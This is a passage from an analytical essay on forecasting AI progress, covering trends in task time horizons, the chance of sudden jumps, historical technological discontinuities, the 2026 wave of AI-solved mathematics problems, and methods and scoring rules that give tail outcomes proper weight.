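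The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

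The trend may also apply only to tidy tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with records of AI performance on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. Employees may give better models messier tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, a forecaster predicting AI's effects on actual research should give the faster trend less weight than one predicting METR's next result.

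### Why a forecast halfway between two trends can mislead

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 27 hours and looks 24 months ahead. The forecaster thinks horizons are equally likely to double every 7 months, as they once did, or every 3.6 months.

| Forecast | Time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | about 290 hours |
| Halfway between the two growth rates | about 890 hours |
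| Mean, with equal odds on each trend | about 1,500 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 2,700 hours |

The slow trend gives 3.4 doublings and the fast one 6.7. The midpoint, about 5 doublings, gives 890 hours. That figure is a legitimate median but too low as a mean, and it doesn't describe either of the futures the forecaster has in mind.

The range around the central figure matters more. A forecaster who answers 890 hours and allows for a factor of two in either direction gives a range of 445 to 1,780, and both trends' predictions fall outside it. The compromise leaves out the uncertainty about which trend will hold, and it lowers the probability the forecaster assigns to reaching 2,000 hours from 50% to almost zero.

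In early 2025, Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one. This was defensible at the time because the two trends had not yet moved far apart. Todd later admitted also giving too little weight to further acceleration.

Bayes' rule shows how soon a forecaster should abandon the halfway position. Suppose one new measurement lands exactly on the fast trend line. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the odds in favor of the fast trend are multiplied by

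exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the gap between the two trends in doublings and s is the standard deviation of the errors. The next table starts from equal odds.

| Months since the trends separated | Gap in doublings | Chance of the fast trend if s is half a doubling | Chance of the fast trend if s is one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 58% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 79% | 58% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 99.5% | 79% |

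The larger error is realistic for some models. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. That was a reasonable reading of one noisy result. But the gap between the trends keeps growing while the measurement error need not, and results from several models with independent errors distinguish the trends sooner than a result from one. A forecaster who is still halfway between the trends after two years of results that follow the faster one has ignored strong evidence.

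A trend that keeps accelerating is harder to handle. AI now contributes to AI research, so faster progress could accelerate it further. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches about 2,700 hours in 24 months. If each doubling after the first takes 5% less time than the one before, it reaches about 6,500 hours, and if each takes 10% less, about 37,000. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Such estimates depend heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which nobody can yet measure well because a few months of data can't distinguish 5% from 10%. A forecaster can therefore get the current trend exactly right and still leave out most of the upper tail.

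### A jump with a 10% chance each year

Now suppose that a jump has a 10% chance of happening each year, independently of what happened before. Over three years the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

If a jump has a 10% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says "no jump" will be right nine years out of ten on average. Ordinary scoring rules such as squared error barely penalize this. Under squared error, where lower is better, always saying 0% has an expected yearly score of 0.10, while correctly saying 10% scores 0.09. It could take many decades of forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once a jump occurs.

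Quiet years are also weak evidence about the true probability. Ten years without a jump would happen 90% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and 35% of the time if it were 10%. A forecaster who initially considered the two equally likely should still give the higher one a 28% probability after ten quiet years. Their overall estimate of the yearly chance would fall only from 5.5% to 3.5%. Even with a yearly chance of 25%, about one decade in eighteen would pass without a jump.

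Economists call this difficulty the peso problem. Mexico held its currency at a fixed rate against the dollar from 1954 until August 1976. In the years before the peso fell, traders priced contracts for future delivery as if a devaluation might come. Anyone who compared those prices with actual exchange rates up to the summer of 1976 would have found a persistent bias toward pessimism, although the traders were allowing for a real risk.

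A forecaster has to treat a possible jump as a separate scenario with its own probability, which past data on the trend can't supply. If a jump worth five doublings has a 10% chance of happening next year, raising the central forecast by 10% of the jump, or half a doubling, would make it too high if no jump happens and far too low if one does. With a trend break, an intermediate forecast could at least turn out to be right, because the new rate may lie between the two candidate rates.

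### What past technologies suggest about the odds

One alternative is to look at jumps in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history*, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2020), reports on a search through 37 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Ten events each put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its previous course, and another five put a trend between 10 and 100 years ahead. Grace found 48 other jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too noisy or short for these to be clearly remarkable.

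Nuclear weapons are among the clearest cases of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. By contrast, progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

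About a third of the trends contained at least one of the century-sized jumps. That is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Turning the results into a yearly probability for AI is harder still. Grace gives an average of 0.001 large jumps per trend per year, which implies a 0.3% chance of a jump in the next three years. But she also reports that 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large jumps. If AI developers set ten new records a year on some benchmark, that rate implies a 13% chance of a jump each year. The study therefore supports either a negligible or a substantial probability, depending on whether the rate per year or the rate per data point applies to AI.

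Neither figure transfers directly, because AI progresses much faster than most of these technologies did. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even ten years of progress is 33 doublings, a factor of about ten billion. The jump from 27 to 864 hours, a factor of 32, would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AI, but it is far too small for Grace's list.

The number of jumps found also depends on which trends are chosen. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities, including the less certain ones, for features of products and 0.7 for other measures. People often have little reason to improve a single feature until a new use makes it valuable. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles up, when the earlier record was around 1 mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Critics of jump counts therefore prefer measures that many people were already trying hard to improve,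 such as the overall cost of doing a job, and expect steadier progress on them. On this view, a jump on one AI benchmark is much more likely than a jump in AI's total economic value.

Whether a result counts as a jump can also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But the growth of British warships looked closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Similarly, if AI progress feeds on itself, a result that looks like a jump from a straight line may lie on an accelerating curve.

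Grace's data also suggest that jumps often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends whose rate changed fairly sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also raise the probability of faster progress afterward, instead of assuming that the old rate will resume from a higher level.

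### How well do people notice change?

People often react to signs of change without allowing enough for how likely change was or how reliable the signs are. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed participants a sequence of red and blue balls. The balls came at first from a mostly red source, but at any point the draws could switch to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colors in each source. After every ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

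The right answer depends on the setting. Suppose the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%, and a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has occurred rises to only 3%. If the chance of a switch is 20% and a blue ball is nine times as likely after it, the probability should rise to 69%. Participants' answers differed too little between settings. They tended to overreact when the source was stable and the balls were weak evidence, and to underreact when the source was unstable and the balls were strong evidence.

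*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments and in betting and financial markets. People inferred too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. The paper attributes this to people knowing which direction to revise their beliefs but being unsure how far, so they react too similarly to weak and strong evidence.

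For example, a forecaster might give rapid AI progress a 5% chance. A minor benchmark gain that should multiply the odds by 1.2 would justify raising the probability to 6%, but a forecaster who treats it as a factor of 2 would raise it to 10%. A major result that should multiply the odds by 20 would justify 51%, but a forecaster who treats it as a factor of 5 would only reach 21%. The forecaster could therefore overreact to AI news most weeks and underreact to the few results that matter most.

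These findings are consistent with forecasters adjusting only partway to the faster AI trend, though caution about noisy data would lead them to do the same. The findings also concern a change that may already have happened, so they don't show how people judge the chance of a future jump before any sign of it appears.

The record of recession forecasts covers both situations. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Consensus forecasts had predicted only 5 of the 153 recessions by April of the year before they began. Forecasters lowered their figures as a recession approached, but they missed most of its depth until the year was nearly over. They also missed strong booms, so neither optimism nor pessimism alone explains the errors.

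Missing recessions in a central forecast is not necessarily a mistake. There were 153 recessions in 63 countries over 23 years, so a country had about an 11% chance of one in a given year, close to the 10% in the jump example. A forecaster who knew that risk exactly would still usually publish a median with positive growth. The slow revisions are better evidence of underreaction, because they continued after the economy had begun to shrink.

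Probabilities provide a fairer test. *Forecasting Recessions* (Rudebusch and Williams, 2009) examined the probabilities that American professional forecasters gave to a fall in output. Those probabilities had almost no power to predict recessions a few quarters ahead. A simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did better, so the forecasters had neglected public information about the tail. AI forecasters have no warning signal with a comparable record.

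### Did mathematics jump in 2026?

Few forecasters expected AI to solve famous open problems in mathematics as soon as it did. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million award, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

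The advance went well beyond a few famous cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than the total for 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

By AI Impacts' measure, this was a large jump. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer solutions, so the wave was worth more than 34 years of earlier progress. A separate estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which gives notable conjectures a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, resolving 32% of them would take

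100 × log₂(1 / 0.68) = 56 years.

Both figures are rough. Conjectures that people remember are not a random sample, and AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its estimate.

The 2054 median is weak evidence of how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution. A researcher with that median who assumed the same chance every year would have put about 4% on a solution by September 2026, and one who expected the chance to rise over time would have put less. Todd stated a tail probability, 7% by December 2027, and now calls it badly wrong, though a single result can't establish that. Todd's reasons are more informative. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and finding new ideas.

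### Steady gains and sudden results

The surge in solved problems could have come from a steady rise in AI ability. Human mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so those still open tend to be slightly too hard for them. An AI system that improves steadily would solve almost none of these for years and then many in quick succession. Suppose the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve and AI ability rises by one standard deviation every six months.

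| AI ability relative to the average open problem | Share of problems within reach |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% |
| 2 below | 2% |
| 1 below | 16% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 1 above | 84% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the number of newly solvable problems goes from almost none to a third of the total.

The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped in a similar way. Planes had been improving for 16 years before anyone flew one nonstop across the ocean in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Until then their range had been too short, so years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile and notes that observers could have predicted that jump. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at thousands of miles an hour, so anyone who followed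 the trends in rockets could have worked out that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had enough range.

Researchers have debated a version of this threshold effect in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. For a 100-step proof, that probability is 0.6% when p is 95%, 37% when p is 99% and 90% when p is 99.9%. A score that gives credit for each correct step would show gradual improvement.

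The objection explains why the jump occurs, but the jump remains. A proof with one wrong step may be worthless, so all-or-nothing scoring often measures what mathematicians care about. Repeated attempts also make the threshold easier to reach. A model with a 0.6% chance of success has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 1,000 independent attempts, and a computer proof checker can identify it. A modest gain in reliability or more spending on computing can therefore take a model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

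Several facts support the threshold explanation for mathematics. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a year before the surge. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) recalls that AI went from an interesting toy in the summer of 2025 to useful for a lot of work by late autumn, and astonishing by early 2026. The Riemann hypothesis was also proved in stages. OpenAI's October results included a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, about six weeks before the full proof.

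Terence Tao described the threshold before the 2026 results. He predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would be able to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, with many solutions appearing suddenly. This forecast required only steady improvement and a system that someone could run on many problems at once, not a jump in ability.

OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to its agents and in October announced solutions to at least 372, or 9%, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The company chose when to run the agents and when to publish, so it released on one day results that would otherwise have appeared over weeks or months.

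Other details suggest that ability itself also rose sharply. *New Math from OpenAI*, on the blog thezvi, reports that a single model produced the October results, mostly from one prompt per problem, and that 90 of the solved problems were on a list of the top 500 open problems. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. If the company had barely crossed a threshold, one might expect the solutions to require much more effort. A direct test would give a series of older models the same 4,000 problems and the same computing budget. A smooth rise in the number solved would support steady improvement, while a near-zero score for every model but the latest would support a jump. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, or even which problems its agents failed to solve.

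The disagreement resembles an older one about "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the transition would be gradual, and defined gradual as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano reasoned that many people work on anything valuable, so a slightly worse version usually comes first. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change, in which AI passes a critical level and then improves far faster than earlier trends would imply.

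In late 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI's win is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, favoring it by about two to one, and a fast but continuous trend would have produced the same result. Gradual change can also be fast. Christiano now predicts very rapid progress soon, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

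On balance, the evidence favors a fast rise in ability that crossed a threshold, though the size of the last step is still uncertain. But a steady trend would have helped a forecaster in December 2024 only if it came with an estimate of where the threshold lay. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten units. The forecaster then faces a 10% chance of a surge in the first year, as they might with an unpredictable jump. Five years without a surge would raise the chance for the sixth year to 20%, whereas a forecaster unsure how often unpredictable jumps occur would lower their estimate after the same five years.

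## Which methods give tails their proper weight, and do they work?

Several methods can expose an underweighted tail, but no published study appears to show that any of them makes forecasts of sudden AI progress more accurate. The best-supported advice is to ask forecasters for several points on the distribution and score all of them. Every method can also make the tail too heavy, so it helps to know which error the method is meant to correct.

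### Asking for more than a median

A survey that collects only medians can't show whether a forecaster's distribution has a thin or a heavy tail. Asking for a 90th percentile as well can reveal a range that is too narrow. Asking for the chance of passing a high threshold shows how much probability the forecaster gives to an extreme result.

Asking for a percentile and asking for the odds of passing a threshold tend to produce opposite errors. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers gave tails that were too thin when they stated percentiles and too fat when they judged odds. A survey can include both questions so that people can compare their answers. Suppose someone puts the 90th percentile for the best AI model's time horizon at 200 hours, then later gives a 25% chance to a horizon above 200 hours. The first answer implies a 10% chance, so the person has to reconsider at least one of them. The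 right figure may well lie in between, and a survey with only the threshold question would probably have recorded too fat a tail.

### Showing forecasters what their answers imply

When people don't account for a tail scenario in their overall forecast, a survey team can calculate their implied forecast, show it to them beside the stated one and invite them to revise. Karger and colleagues did something similar, and the group results barely changed.

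This is weak evidence against the method, because the check was so lax that it would miss almost any ordinary gap. It also used only medians, even where respondents had given 10th and 90th percentiles, so a thin upper tail could never trigger it. The researchers invited only experts and superforecasters to revise their answers. The public's median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress still fell from 3.8% to 3.5%, but only because the researchers dropped inconsistent answers. The process made most forecasts of labor force participation slightly more extreme, so its effect had no consistent direction across outcomes.

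A stricter check could still lead forecasters to shrink the tail. Someone with an overall forecast of 2.5% and an implied forecast of 3.2% can remove the contradiction by raising the overall forecast, but they could instead lower the probability of rapid progress or the growth they expect from it.

Research on AI forecasters suggests that people should revisit their reasons as well as their probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added related questions, such as the opposite of each event and easier or harder versions of it. They trained a small language model to read all the probabilities and the reasoning behind them, then revise them together. They measured accuracy on 1,587 questions with the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts.

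| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model that reconciles them | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did less for accuracy, and one of them made it worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The equivalent for a human panel would be to show people what they wrote about each scenario next to the conflicting numbers. That extrapolates from machines to people, and the study didn't test the rule for weighting scenarios.

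### Changing the graph and the list of scenarios

A survey team can test whether a chart of past values pulls forecasts toward the baseline by asking each person for one forecast before showing the chart and another afterward. The difference between the two measures the chart's influence on that person. This method targets forecasts that are too mild, a problem coherence checks miss.

Withholding the chart altogether deprives forecasters of the evidence in past values. Someone who doesn't know that US growth has averaged about 2.4% might guess 5%, and their forecast would then have a heavier tail only because they lacked that information.

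Small changes in presentation can also have unexpected effects, at least on AI models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave a model 60 days of stock returns and asked for the probabilities that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. Adding a table of how often each range had occurred made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to start from those frequencies and then apply judgment made the answers much less coherent, as did adding a news headline. The experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy, so it can't show which presentation gives the best forecast.

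Another remedy is to add an open-ended scenario beyond the most extreme one. This helps when "rapid" covers everything from progress just past the threshold to something far faster. But people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see, so adding a fast scenario can inflate the total for fast progress. For example, someone whose considered probability of rapid or faster progress is 9%, but whose answers shift 20% of the way toward equal probabilities, would state about 14% if one of three scenarios is fast and about 17% if two of four are.

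A survey can avoid this by asking in two steps. It first asks for the chance of progress at least as fast as the rapid scenario, then for the share of that chance that belongs to progress far faster than the rapid scenario. Answers of 14% and 20% give the extreme scenario a 2.8% chance without changing the 14% total. Respondents also need to forecast outcomes for the extreme scenario, or it will add nothing to the implied mean.

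### Scoring a 1% forecast against a 5% forecast

Good scoring rules reward people for stating the probability they believe, but some give little incentive to get small probabilities right. The next table compares the scores for forecasts of 1% and 5% for the same event. The logarithmic score here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better under both rules.

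| | Brier, 1% forecast | Brier, 5% forecast | Logarithmic, 1% forecast | Logarithmic, 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.9801 | 0.9025 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average if the true chance is 5% | 0.0491 | 0.0475 | 0.240 | 0.199 |

If the true chance of an event is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% instead of 1% improves their average Brier score by only 3%, but their average logarithmic score by 17%. The logarithmic score therefore does more to discourage forecasters from dismissing the tail. Its penalty is infinite when an event forecast at 0% happens, so a contest may need a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%.

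Neither rule identifies the better forecaster quickly. Suppose one forecaster always says 1%, another always says 5%, and one of them is right. The next table shows how often each rule fails to give the correct forecaster the better total score.

| Independent questions | True chance | Brier score fails | Logarithmic score fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 200 | 5% | 12% | 3% |
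| 200 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Keeping the failure rate near 5% in both cases takes about 200 questions with the logarithmic score and about 300 with the Brier score. The outcomes of AI questions share causes, which raises the number further. A correlation of only 0.05 makes 200 questions equivalent to about 18 independent ones, by the earlier formula for correlated questions.

In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI solved one in September. Someone who had said 1% now has a worse score than those who said 5%, but one result can't show that 5% was too low.

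Shared causes can also distort contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin flip decides whether a series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Before any flips, the right forecast of heads for each coin is 50%. That forecast has the best average score across the two cases, but its expected score is worse than that of always saying two-thirds if the coins favor heads, or one-third if they favor tails. A contest on AI benchmarks that pays only the winner would encourage people to forecast as if they were certain of fast or slow progress. Paying everyone according to their score removes that incentive.

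### The forecaster's dilemma

After a surprise, people tend to praise those who predicted it and blame those who didn't. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and a court later sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed why judging forecasts this way rewards exaggeration. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that were one-third predictable. One forecaster used all the predictable information, another ignored it and always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 standard deviations to the first forecaster's figure.

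| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Gives the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but looked best when only extreme outcomes were scored. A review of AI forecasts that begins with 2026's breakthroughs in mathematics favors extreme forecasts in the same way, because it leaves out the years when predictions of a breakthrough failed.

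Threshold-weighted scores concentrate on the tail without this bias. The forecaster gives the chance of exceeding each of several high thresholds, and every outcome counts, including the ordinary ones:

score = sum over the high thresholds of (stated chance of exceeding it − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the outcome exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives time horizons a 40% chance of exceeding 100 hours, 10% of exceeding 500 and 5% of exceeding 1,000. An exaggerator says 90%, 60% and 50%. If the horizon reaches 1,200 hours, the exaggerator wins by 0.42 to 2.07. If it stays below 100, the exaggerator loses by 1.42 to 0.17. If the first forecaster's probabilities are correct, their average scores will be 0.38 for the first forecaster and 1.08 for the exaggerator.

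In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind put the extremist last again but barely separated the other two forecasters, who scored 0.018 and 0.019. In their main tests of statistical power, weighted scores were no better than the ordinary logarithmic score at detecting a wrong forecast. Weighting changes which errors count, but it can't make up for having few extreme events to score.

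Grouping questions by the forecast instead of the outcome also avoids the dilemma. A reviewer can take every event that someone gave a 5% chance and count how many happened. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) separately checks how often outcomes pass a threshold and how severe they are when they do. For example, about a tenth of outcomes should exceed the forecast's 90th percentile, and about half of those should also exceed the 95th. If too many exceed the 90th, the forecaster gave the tail too little probability. If the right number exceed the 90th but most of them also exceed the 95th, the forecaster underestimated how severe tail outcomes would be. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecaster can pass the usual calibration tests and still fail in the tail.

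### Questions that nobody can settle soon

None of these scores helps with a forecast for 2050 or with the risk of human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock proposed rewarding people for predicting other good forecasters' answers. In their main method, reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly divide forecasters into groups and reward each member for predicting another group's forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard at finding the truth, their own best strategy is to do the same.

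Karger and coauthors tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks with answers they could check. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), it produced significantly more accurate answers than no incentive. It did slightly worse than paying for accuracy, but the difference was not significant. A second study applied the method to a question without an observable outcome, so it couldn't test accuracy.

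The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it discourages people from reporting unusual knowledge. In the earlier panel, eight forecasters gave a jump in AI capability a 2% chance and two gave it 40%. If the target is the other group's median and opinion there is similar, someone with good evidence for 40% will score best by answering 2%. If most forecasters underweight the tail, reciprocal scoring will reinforce the error. Asking people for their own forecast as well as their prediction of others' at least keeps the minority view on record.

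The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of others' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the probabilities of human extinction by 2100 given by the participants who were best and worst at predicting others' forecasts.

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
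|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Domain experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The participants who best predicted the group's views may have understood opposing arguments better, in which case their lower estimates deserve more trust. But they may simply have held typical views. Most participants gave low probabilities, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a low estimate would predict the group well whether or not that estimate was right.

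Forecasters can also use near-term indicators to learn about distant outcomes. Before the results arrive, they say how likely an indicator is in each scenario. Suppose someone gives rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. They think AI has a 90% chance of reaching a 40-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2027 if progress is rapid, and a 40% chance otherwise. If AI reaches it, their probability of rapid progress should rise to 27%. If it doesn't, the probability should fall to 3%. Writing down these probabilities in advance makes it harder to explain away the result, though the update is only as reliable as the two conditional probabilities.

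### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI systems can answer hundreds of linked questions in separate sessions, so they could produce scenario forecasts much more cheaply than a human panel could. They are already good at ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company.

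Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Researchers can check conditional forecasts in simulated worlds by making the condition come true. For *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger used Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and continued playing. They could then score forecasts of what would happen under that change. In small pilots with nine models and two such changes, every model's forecasts were on average closer to the outcome with information about the change than without it.

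In a control experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one, and 0.360 with a real change of government. Its forecasts were much worse with the real condition, so the model was responding to the condition's content and not merely to the word "if". The pilots are too small to settle whether AI systems handle conditions well.

The systems also give contradictory probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their probabilities. One model gave two neighboring ranges of stock returns probabilities of 40% and 38.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7% instead of 78.3%. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models were usually more accurate. Questions that linked two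 stocks or several days produced more contradictions, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Scenario forecasts may be especially prone to contradictions because they link many events. Researchers could apply this test to forecasts for 2030 now, since it doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

In tests of growing quantities, more capable AI models tended to put the upper tail too high. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked up to 30 models for percentiles of quantities whose growth can accelerate and then collapse. In the Freeciv games, more capable models made better forecasts 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead, mainly because they raised their 90th percentiles to follow growth that later broke down. The same happened with simulated epidemics, but not with quantities that grew linearly before a crash.

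In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting prices during Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation and noted that a currency reform could stabilize them, but its median was about seven million times too high. The lower tail can also be too thin. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes for civilizations' treasuries fell below the models' 10th percentiles, when only a tenth should have.

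Whether these errors were visible depended on the score. When Merrill and colleagues used the Brier score for a single threshold, more capable models appeared to forecast better. With a score covering the whole distribution, those models appeared to forecast worse at long horizons. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring either the whole distribution or several thresholds in the upper tail.

Forecasts of AI progress may err in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that the leading AI systems used for forecasting have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. The difference may arise because models extend the curve when given only a series of numbers, but start from historical base rates when given a question in words.

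Prompts do not reliably fix either error. Merrill and colleagues found that naming the country and the disease fixed the problem for COVID-19 cases, but naming the crisis had no effect for hyperinflation. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to adopt a fast-progress view raises all its estimates about AI without making it work out that view's implications.

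### What to publish beside the median

Even a sound forecast can mislead readers who see only its median. The earlier forecaster, who gave a 60% probability to a time horizon of 40 hours, 30% to 100 hours and 10% to 1,000 hours, could publish this table.

| Scenario | Probability | Time horizon (hours) | Contribution to the mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 60% | 40 | 24 |
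| Progress speeds up | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Progress jumps | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Overall | 100% | Median 40 | Mean 154 |

The table shows that the jump accounts for about two-thirds of the mean. Readers can also substitute their own weights. For example, giving the jump 5% and moving the rest to the recent trend produces a mean of 106 hours.

The choice of upper percentile matters too. The jump here has a probability of exactly 10%, so the 90th percentile is only 100 hours, whereas the 95th is 1,000. Even the 95th percentile could miss a scenario with a 4% chance. Publishing the chance of exceeding a fixed threshold, such as 500 hours, avoids this problem.

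In the same breakdown of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, slow progress contributes 0.77 percentage points to the implied mean of 2.47%, moderate progress 1.23 and rapid progress 0.46.

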